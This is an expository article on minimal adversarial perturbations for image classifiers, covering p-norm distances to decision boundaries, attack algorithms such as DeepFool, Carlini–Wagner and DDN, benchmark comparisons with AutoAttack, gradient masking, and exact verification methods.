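# Minimal adversarial perturbations and the distance from inputs to a neural network's decision boundary

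## What the distance to a decision boundary is and how it is measured

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network give a different answer. Most of the research concerns networks that classify photographs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) includes a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle". The size of the smallest alteration that changes the label is the photograph's distance to the network's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the predicted class changes.

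The distance from an input to the decision boundary matters for two reasons. Someone who wants to fool the network must alter the input by at least this distance, and the distance is often very short compared with the random noise that the same network tolerates, which needs explaining. Nobody has a formula for the distance in a trained network. Attack algorithms bound it from above by finding a change that works, and certificates bound it from below by proving that no change below a stated size works. Researchers also sample the boundary around real inputs and prove theorems about how far typical inputs can lie from the boundary of any classifier.

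Research on fooling learned classifiers dates back to at least 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the problem its present form. Given an image and a label, they looked for the nearest image, in Euclidean distance, that the network would assign that label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states this as a constrained minimisation, in which the new image must get the chosen label and keep all its pixel values within the permitted range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that some of the altered photographs were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart.

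### Scores, boundary and minimal change

A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A network therefore takes the image as a list of n = 3,072 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level, and researchers divide by 255 so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images in ten classes.

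From these coordinates the network computes one number for each class, the class score or logit, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Write δ for a change to the input x, and ‖δ‖_p for the size of that change in a chosen measure p. The distance is then

r_p(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖_p for which x + δ gets a different predicted class from x, with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

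Strictly, the change must go slightly past the boundary, because the scores are tied on it. The change can lead to any other class. Requiring a particular one, as Szegedy and colleagues did, can increase the minimum distance but never decrease it. Limits on pixel values have the same effect. A coordinate that is already at 0 cannot go lower, so some changes that would otherwise reach the boundary are unavailable.

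### Four measures of size

Four measures of the size of a change are in common use, all called p-norms. For p = 0, the size is the number of coordinates that change (this is not a true norm, though it is called one). For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, for p = 2 the Euclidean length, and for p = ∞ the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The table gives the sizes of some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

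| Change | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve coordinates, from 0 to 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Every coordinate, by 1/255 | 3,072 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every coordinate, by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The Euclidean length in the last row is 8/255 times √n, where n = 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. For any perturbation, the Euclidean length is at least the largest absolute change and at most √n times it. The sum of the absolute changes is likewise at least the Euclidean length and at most √n times it. The same inequalities hold for the distances r_∞, r_2 and r_1. A distance in one of these norms therefore determines the distance in the next only to within a factor of about 55 for an image this small, and the factor grows with the size of the image.

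Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks at a single fixed limit on the size of the change to the input, called the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary budgets as 12 for p = 1, 0.5 for p = 2 and 8/255 for p = ∞. These budgets allow quite different changes. The p = 1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to 12, which is enough to move twelve coordinates across their full range or every coordinate by about one grey level. The p = 2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, so no coordinate can move by more than half its range. The p = ∞ budget allows every coordinate to change by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length about three and a half times the p = 2 budget.

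None of the four norms reliably measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every coordinate by 1. The Euclidean length of that change is 55.4, the greatest distance possible between two images of this size, yet a viewer would hardly notice it. Changes of the same size can also look different from each other. Brightening a whole picture by eight grey levels has the same size in all four norms as raising some coordinates by eight and lowering the others by eight in a random pattern, provided that no coordinate hits its limits, but the first looks like slightly stronger light and the second like grain. A small p-norm is a decent sign that two images look alike, but a large one is very weak evidence that they look different. A popular alternative in computer vision was to measure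 the Euclidean distance between the internal features that a network computes from two images, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that those features may place images that no person can distinguish in completely different classes.

### The distance to a flat boundary

For one kind of classifier the minimisation has an exact answer, and much of the later reasoning about networks starts from it. Suppose there are two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. The boundary f(x) = 0 is then flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in 3,072. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so a δ that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how far a change of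 given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. Euclidean length is its own dual, while the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value are duals of each other. Since |w·δ| has to equal |f(x)|, the size of δ is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. A suitable δ attains this bound. For p = 2, move straight along w, at right angles to the boundary. For p = ∞, move every coordinate by the same amount, each in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. For p = 1, spend the whole change on the coordinate with the heaviest weight. Hence

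r_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply this formula at each step of an iterative attack algorithm. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove a similar closed form for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

Suppose n = 3,072, f(x) = 1, and w has Euclidean length 1 with all its weights equal. Each weight is then 1/55.4, or about 0.018.

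- The Euclidean distance is 1/1 = 1.
- For the largest single change, the dual norm is the sum of the weights, 55.4, and the distance is 1/55.4, about 0.018. That is 4.6 of the 255 grey levels.
- For the sum of changes, the dual norm is the largest weight, 0.018, and the distance is about 55.

Whether the input is "close" to the boundary depends on the measure. Reaching the boundary takes a shift of fewer than five grey levels in every coordinate, which is hard to see, but these shifts add up to a total change of 55, several times the customary budget of 12. The measures differ this much because the weights are spread across the coordinates. If all the weight were on a single coordinate, the distance would be 1 in all three measures, and reaching the boundary would require moving that coordinate from one end of its range to the other. Two classifiers with flat boundaries at the same Euclidean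 distance from an input can therefore differ by a factor of 55 in how well they withstand small changes to every pixel.

The formula leaves out the limits on pixel values. In this example, that matters little for p = 2 and p = ∞ unless many coordinates are already at 0 or 1. For p = 1, changing one coordinate by 55 is impossible, but because the weights are equal, the same total change can be spread over many coordinates with the same effect. For p = 0, the distance depends heavily on the limits. Without them, a large enough change to any one coordinate would reach the boundary. With them, each coordinate of a uniform mid-grey image can move by only 0.5, which shifts the score by at most 0.009, so reaching the boundary requires changing 111 coordinates.

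With more than two classes, each other class has its own flat boundary with the predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each boundary and take the smallest. Each distance is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 1 is at distance 1 if the weight difference has dual norm 1, while a class that trails by 2 is at distance 0.5 if the weight difference has dual norm 4.

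### Score margin and input distance

The score margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. People often read it as confidence. It has different units from the distance to the boundary, although machine-learning texts use the word "margin" for both. Multiplying w and b by 10 in the example above makes every score ten times as large and raises f(x) from 1 to 10. It also makes ‖w‖_q ten times as large, so r_p(x) does not change. The boundary stays in place because f and 10f are zero at the same points. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, rescales a linear classifier in this way so that the score of the nearest training point has absolute value 1. The distance from that point to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖.

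Multiplying all of a neural network's class scores by 10 doesn't change its predictions or the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but it can change the network's confidence. If softmax converts the scores of two classes into probabilities, increasing the margin between them from 1 to 10 raises the confidence from 73% to 99.995%. A network can therefore assign a probability near 100% to its prediction for an image that is very close to the boundary.

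Within a single linear classifier, a larger score means a greater distance from the boundary, because every input shares the same weights. This need not hold for a neural network, whose scores change more steeply in some regions than in others. An input with a large margin in a steep region may be closer to the boundary than one with a small margin in a flat region.

### Random noise and the nearest error

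The flat boundary also shows why a network can shrug off heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny chosen change. Add to every coordinate an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across. That part is the sum of the n random numbers, each times the matching entry of a vector of length 1, and such a sum is again Gaussian with standard deviation s, whatever n is. If the boundary is at Euclidean distance r, the noise crosses it when this one number exceeds r, which happens with probability

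Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The noise as a whole is much longer than s. Its squared length is a sum of n terms that average s², so its length is close to s√n.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, the boundary must be 2.33s, or about 0.23, from the image. In three dimensions a typical noise vector has length 0.17, so the nearest error is a little farther from the image than a typical noisy copy is. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error, although the error rate and the boundary are the same. In high dimensions the noisy copies lie near the surface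 of a sphere around the image, and almost all of that surface is close to the equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of it has to pass close to the centre.

In the equal-weights example, where the boundary is at distance 1, an error rate of 1% requires s = 0.43 and noise of length 24. Noise that strong would push many pixels out of their range, and clipping them back would change the result somewhat, so the formula works best for moderate noise. It is exact only when the boundary is flat.

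### What counts as a successful change

So far a change has succeeded when the prediction changes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different criteria in the literature. They differ in what the prediction on the altered input x′ has to disagree with:

- the prediction on the original input (prediction change);
- the true label of the original input (corrupted instance);
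- the true label of the altered input itself (error region).

The three agree if the classifier is right about the original input and no permitted change alters the true label. Both conditions are usually reasonable for correctly classified photographs and small budgets. For example, a photograph of a whale still shows a whale after its pixels change by a few grey levels.

In other settings, the criteria give very different distances. The simplest case is a classifier that is always right. It makes no errors, so its distance to an error is infinite under the error-region criterion. Under the other two criteria the distance is finite, because a large enough change turns an input into a genuine member of another class, and the classifier's correct answer for that class counts as a failure.

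Diochnos and colleagues study a less trivial case, in which inputs are strings of bits and the label is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on two bits, but the classifier has learned to require those two and eighteen others. For the string of all zeros, the true label and the prediction are both "no". Flipping the two relevant bits changes the true label to "yes" while the prediction stays "no", so two flips are enough to cause an error. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria don't count this error, because the prediction has not changed and still matches the original string's true label. Under either criterion, an attack would need all twenty flips to succeed. Averaged over all strings, the prediction-change distance is about 10 flips and the error-region distance about 1. The classifier would therefore seem robust if measured by prediction change,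 although it is wrong on a quarter of all unperturbed strings.

Different branches of the research use different criteria. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a change in the model's prediction, Scionis and colleagues compare the prediction with the original input's true label, and both Prescott and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues prove their theorems for the error region. Using a number from one branch in another requires assuming that the permitted changes do not alter the true label. That assumption is safe at 8/255 but becomes more doubtful as the distances grow.

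### From single distances to a robustness curve

Distance to the boundary varies between inputs, so researchers describe a whole network by its robust accuracy. At a budget ε, this is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy when ε = 0, because an input that the network already gets wrong needs no change, and it cannot rise as ε grows.

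Ranking networks by a single point on the curve can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of Euclidean budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. The choice of norm matters even more. One network, trained to resist changes that are small in every coordinate, had a robust accuracy of 66.7% at the usual budget for p = ∞, 62.7% for p = 2 and only 7.8% for p = 1. Another, trained to resist changes whose sizes add up to a small total across coordinates, scored 35.7%, 62.2% and 51.7% at the same budgets. The two networks look about equally robust if only the Euclidean figures are compared. The first probably does so poorly for p = 1 because that budget allows twelve coordinates to be fully switched, as the table of sizes above shows, and each of those coordinates then changes by far more than the network was trained to resist.

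All these percentages are upper bounds. If an attack algorithm fails to find the nearest boundary point, it overestimates the distance, and the measured curve lies above the true one.

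## Searching for the smallest change that alters the output

An attack algorithm can only give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If it finds an input x′ that has every coordinate between 0 and 1 and that the network classifies differently from x, then r_p(x) is at most the size of x′ − x. Anyone can check this by running the network on both inputs. If the algorithm finds nothing, r_p(x) could still be any size, because the network may give the same answer everywhere nearby or the search may have missed a region where it doesn't. Only a proof that covers every change below a given size can rule out a missed region. For some small networks, such proofs give exact distances that researchers can use to check attacks.

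The smallest of several upper bounds is itself an upper bound, so running more attacks can only improve the estimate. Bisection can improve it too. The straight line from x to x′ starts in one class and ends in another, so it must cross the boundary. Bisection repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends get different classes. Ten tests locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

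### Repeated linearisation

In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a search algorithm, DeepFool, on the exact formula for a flat boundary. With two classes and a single score f, the algorithm replaces f near the current point by its tangent plane, moves to the nearest point where the tangent plane is zero, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes. For Euclidean distance, each step is

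δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate, and it takes the place of the weights w of a linear classifier.

For an input with two coordinates, x = (0.4, 0.6), and the score f(x) = 0.5 − x₁x₂, the boundary is the curve x₁x₂ = 0.5. The score at x is 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. The gradient is (−0.6, −0.4), and its squared length is 0.52. The step is therefore −0.26/0.52 = −0.5 times the gradient, or (0.3, 0.2), which leads to (0.7, 0.8). The score there is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06, so the class has changed and the search stops after one step of length 0.361.

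The nearest boundary point is close to (0.634, 0.788), at distance 0.301. DeepFool's answer is a valid upper bound on this distance, but it is 20% too large. Most of the excess arises because the score falls faster along the step than its tangent plane does, so the step overshoots. Using bisection to find where the step crosses the boundary reduces its length to 0.302, and the small remaining error comes from a slightly wrong direction.

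If the score falls more slowly than the tangent plane predicts, the first step stops short of the boundary and the algorithm linearises again. Each later step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure need not find the smallest change. Because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, the researchers multiply the final change by 1.02 to cross it. With more than two classes, each step compares the tangent planes for all the other classes and moves to the nearest one.

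On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector. A one-step attack that shifts every coordinate by the same amount needed 12%. The 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues needed 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one. DeepFool in its basic form does not enforce the limits on pixel values. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiniFool* that such attacks can produce negative pixels. A change that does this gives no bound on r_p(x) as defined here.

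### A penalty for staying in the old class

Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* refined their approach in 2016. The resulting algorithm, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ).

Here g is the amount by which the highest other class score exceeds the score of the chosen class, or zero once the chosen class has the highest score. The constant c weights g against the size of the change. If c is too small, the minimisation leaves the image almost unchanged and the class stays the same. A value that is too large makes the change bigger than necessary, because its size then has little effect on the total being minimised. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c, using a binary search to find the smallest one that works. In the 2016 tests,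 the distance found with this value was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Each image needs its own search for c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for images of handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

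The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps each altered coordinate between 0 and 1 by writing it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w. The choice of g matters more. Of the seven functions tried in 2016, the best gave distances about a third as long as the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the altered one, so a c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

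The method needs changes for other norms. For p = ∞, a penalty on the size of the change acts only on the largest coordinate, so the search can oscillate between two coordinates as each in turn becomes the largest. The 2016 attack instead penalises every coordinate that changes by more than a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. For particle physics, Flek and colleagues divide the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's measurement uncertainty, so a change counts as small if detector error could have produced it.

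### Following the boundary with a variable radius

Rony and colleagues removed the constant c altogether. Their algorithm, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original and adjusts the sphere's radius as it goes. One iteration works as follows:

1. Take a step of set length along the gradient of the loss, whatever the gradient's own size.
2. If the current image already gets a different class, multiply the radius by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
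3. Move the new point onto the sphere with this radius, and clip each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1.

When the sphere just touches the boundary, the radius alternates between shrinking and growing. Each pair of iterations multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks until the search no longer finds the other class. From a starting radius of 1, a hundred consecutive successes would reduce it to 0.006, about one and a half grey levels in a single coordinate.

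On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 iterations of DDN took about ten minutes and found changes with a mean length of 0.38, while Carlini–Wagner took over 35 hours and found changes with a mean length of 0.47. On handwritten digits, Carlini–Wagner found slightly shorter changes than DDN with 1,000 iterations, 1.40 compared with 1.42.

Later methods vary this idea. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) works in all four norms and, after a success, shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but pulls every step back towards the original image to counter DeepFool's tendency to drift. Scionis and colleagues added their own method, APGD_min, which takes its first radius from the flat-boundary formula, the score margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

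### Sparse changes and label-only searches

For p = 0, the size of a perturbation is the number of coordinates it changes, which has no useful gradient. The 2016 paper therefore runs the Euclidean attack with every pixel free to change, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. This procedure can't reduce the remaining set of pixels further, though a smaller set may exist. A newer method, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth function that is near 0 for an unchanged coordinate and near 1 for a clearly changed one, and resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs.

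Some searches use only the predicted label. They start from any image in another class, bisect the line to the original to find a boundary point, and then try small random moves, keeping those that reduce the distance without returning to the original class. This works on any classifier, including one whose internals are secret, but it takes many queries. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction, so most trials make almost no progress. A gradient search computes the slope in all 3,072 directions with one backward pass.

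### Searching at a fixed size

Many evaluations instead test whether any change of size at most ε alters the prediction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for such a change by taking gradient steps that increase the loss and projecting the change back within the size limit after each step. Rony and colleagues explain that this problem is easier because the size limit applies only to the change δ, so a simple projection can enforce it. In a minimum-size search, the constraint is on the network's prediction, and no simple projection can enforce that.

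AutoAttack, the usual fixed-size test, runs four attacks in order: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, FAB, and Square, which needs class scores but no gradients. For each image, it reports whether any attack succeeded at one perturbation size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) turned fixed-size attacks into minimum-size ones by searching for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeds. AutoAttack's PGD versions performed very well when used this way, although the repeated runs made one of them three times slower than an attack designed to find minimum-size perturbations.

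A minimum-size search gives the whole robustness curve in a single run, whereas a fixed-size attack would need a separate run for each point on the curve. Suppose the search finds distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for five test images, where the distance of 0 belongs to an image the network already misclassifies. Robust accuracy is 80% at 0, 60% at 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and zero from 1.1 onwards. The area under this curve equals the mean distance, 0.48.

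### How close an attack comes to the best known answer

Since nobody knows the true minimum for a large network, Cinà and colleagues compared each attack with the best result from a whole pool of attacks. They took the shortest distance that any attack found for each image and drew the robustness curve from those distances. Scionis and colleagues later called the resulting score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

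AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*).

In this formula, ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε_min is the perturbation size at which the pool's curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε_min, and A* is the area under the pool's curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the pool on every image and zero if it finds no adversarial perturbation up to ε_min.

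If the distances listed in the five-image example are the smallest that any attack in the pool found, then ρ(0) · ε_min = 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 and A* = 0.48. An attack that finds 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 has area 0.54, so its AOI is 0.34/0.40 = 85%. An AOI near 100% means only that an attack nearly matches the best results in the pool. Its distances could still be larger than the true ones if every attack in the pool missed the same nearby region.

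Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. No attack scored 100% on average. The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for p = 0 (σ-zero, followed by FMN at 85.3%), 93.2% for p = 1, 92.9% for p = 2 (DDN, tied with a PGD variant) and 97.6% for p = ∞. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 41% and 32% for p = 2.

The choice of software affected the results almost as much as the choice of algorithm. For p = 1, the same PGD variant scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library. That library ran it from five random starting points instead of one, which used up the allowance before it reached small perturbation sizes. An older disagreement may have a similar cause. In 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported a mean distance of 0.85 for DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network,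 using its own reimplementation. Two years later, Rony and colleagues obtained 0.18 on a network of the same design with different code.

### Adversarial Frontiers against AutoAttack

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks, rather than ranking single attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass. They used seven methods that search for the smallest perturbation. They also ran each method towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and ran five of the seven from random starting points. A greedy procedure repeatedly gave queries to whichever run raised the average AOI most per query. They built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

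The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensemble, which uses 12,000 queries, on the 13 held-out networks. "Customary size" means the budgets given earlier for CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet it means 40 for p = 1, 3.0 for p = 2 and 4/255 for p = ∞.

| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good by AOI | Ensemble at least as good at the customary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
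| p = 1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| p = 2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| p = ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison by AOI somewhat disadvantages AutoAttack, which gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten perturbation sizes per network and interpolate linearly between the results. The comparison at the customary size favours AutoAttack, which was designed for that test. For p = ∞ the two are practically tied, with AutoAttack ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or two images in a thousand.

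For p = 2, AutoAttack misses some weaknesses. On one ImageNet network, it gave a robust accuracy of 20.3%, which the ensemble brought down to 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore missed a small enough change that existed for at least 48 of the 1,000 test images. The ensemble used more queries than AutoAttack, which averaged about 2,200, but even the 4,000-query version of the ensemble reached 16.8%.

Full curves also change which networks look best. Rankings shift with the size of the permitted change, both on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean changes, as the previous section described, and on ImageNet with p = ∞, where all ten networks moved by at least two places. For example, at a Euclidean size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against p = ∞ changes has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms at once. Their curves cross at larger sizes, and the second network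 has slightly more area under its curve.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by this area, as a share of the area obtained by taking the longest distance that any network achieves for each image. This avoids choosing a perturbation size, but it gives large changes as much weight as small ones, and large changes are more likely to have altered the true label. They also suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve. This shortcut is sound unless a better attack lowers the established curve, which is also an upper bound.

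### Why a measured distance can be too large

A gradient search fails if the gradient doesn't indicate where the boundary is. This is usually called gradient masking, and the best-known case is defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's class scores very large. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't move the boundary, but once the margin reaches about 100, the computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss is practically zero. The search then stays where it started, and the network seems robust.

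*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) describes how the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem by using the scores before softmax, and reports that much simpler attacks also defeat distillation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also treats distillation as an example of masking. Other defences mask the gradient with non-differentiable steps or randomness, and attackers have overcome them by using the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

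One sign of gradient masking is an attack that still fails on many images when very large changes are allowed, because with no limit on size, some change to another class always exists. Another sign is a gradient-free search that finds smaller changes than a gradient search does. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their ensembles, and they warn that these ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that rely on masking. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square, a gradient-free attack.

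Too few steps also inflate the measured distance. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet to 100 steps, split between four values of c, the mean distance was 1.58. With up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values, it was 0.47. If the distance keeps falling as the number of steps grows, the search needs more steps. If it stops falling, that is only weak evidence that the search has found the minimum, because it may be stuck at a point from which no small step helps.

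The starting point of the search matters. DeepFool follows a single path from the original image and cannot recover if that path is a bad one. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes had a mean size of 0.51, while the smallest change found by any of three attacks averaged 0.13. For changes of size up to 0.5, the network's robust accuracy appeared to be 38.3% under DeepFool, but the true figure was at most 0.1%. On a network trained to resist attacks, the averages were 1.49 for DeepFool and 0.66 for the smallest change from the three attacks.

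When a search fails to find the smallest change, running it from several random points exposes the failure because the distances disagree. Much of the effort in a good evaluation goes into these restarts. In the largest ensemble for p = ∞, Scionis and colleagues' procedure used 8,700 of the 12,000 queries on them.

Most searches treat coordinates as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving an altered image rounds its coordinates. Rounding 3,072 coordinates typically adds an error with a Euclidean length of about 0.06. A change of length 0.15 becomes about 8% longer and may no longer cross the boundary, in which case the image regains its original label when it is saved and reloaded. The 2016 attack repairs such images by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and DDN rounds within every iteration so that the search accounts for the effect. If continuous coordinates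 are allowed, as in the definition of r_p(x), the length of the unrounded change is a valid upper bound on r_p(x).

### Robust accuracy of current defences

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation size. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack on 30 networks, most of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 test images per network. The table gives the highest accuracy in each category and the 12,000-query ensemble's result on the same network.

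| Images and permitted size | AutoAttack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, p = 2, size 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞, size 8/255 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet, p = 2, size 3.0 | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, p = ∞, size 4/255 | 53.9% | 54.1% |

These scores come from 1,000 images rather than from the leaderboard itself, so they have a sampling error of about one and a half percentage points. The leaderboard may also list stronger networks than the 30 selected here. On roughly a third of the CIFAR-10 images, the best of these 30 either misclassifies the original image or changes its answer when no coordinate moves by more than eight grey levels.

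## Proving that no smaller change exists

If a certificate rules out every change smaller than 0.15, then the distance r_p(x) is at least 0.15, and no future attack can change that. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.20, the distance is between 0.15 and 0.20. Testing a size within that range narrows it, provided the test ends in either a proof or a counterexample.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete verifiers from incomplete ones. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or finds one. An incomplete verifier may do neither, because it works with a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. If that larger set contains no wrong answer, the proof is valid. If it does contain one, the network may actually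 produce that answer, or the approximation may have introduced it.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Most exact methods apply to networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. A ReLU is a neuron that outputs its input when that input is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Each possible on/off pattern therefore has its own flat-sided region of input space, and the decision boundary inside that region is flat. In principle, a verifier could find the nearest boundary point in each region and keep the smallest distance. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, so it has to rule out most regions without checking them individually.

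A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0), f(x) = 0.5 − h₁ − 2h₂.

At x = (0.5, 0.4), the first neuron is on, the second is off and the score is 0.4. We measure perturbation size with p = ∞. An attack that linearises the score at x, as DeepFool does, replaces f with 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂) and reaches the boundary at (0.7, 0.2), which gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

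For a lower bound, suppose that each coordinate can move by up to 0.15. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, bounds each neuron separately. It finds that h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ at most 0.2, so f is at least 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3. Because this bound on f is negative, it does not rule out a change of class. The bound is too pessimistic because the two neurons can never be active at the same time. Interval arithmetic certifies this input only for changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate.

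Branch and bound repairs this by splitting the problem on the state of the first neuron:

- If it is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off, and f is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
- If it is off, then h₁ = 0, h₂ is at most 0.2, and f is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

The score stays positive in both cases, so no change of size up to 0.15 alters the class. At size 0.18, the second case contains the point (0.32, 0.58), where f = −0.02 and the class changes. The distance therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.18, and solving f = 0 gives exactly 0.175, at (0.325, 0.575). The attack went in the wrong direction because the nearest boundary point lies on the other side of the fold where the neurons switch, where the gradient at x does not lead.

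In a larger network, the verifier drops a case as soon as its lower bound is positive and splits an undecided case on another neuron. At worst, it checks every pattern.

Tjeng and colleagues instead hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, as a mixed-integer programme. For a ReLU with output y, whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they add a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

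y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

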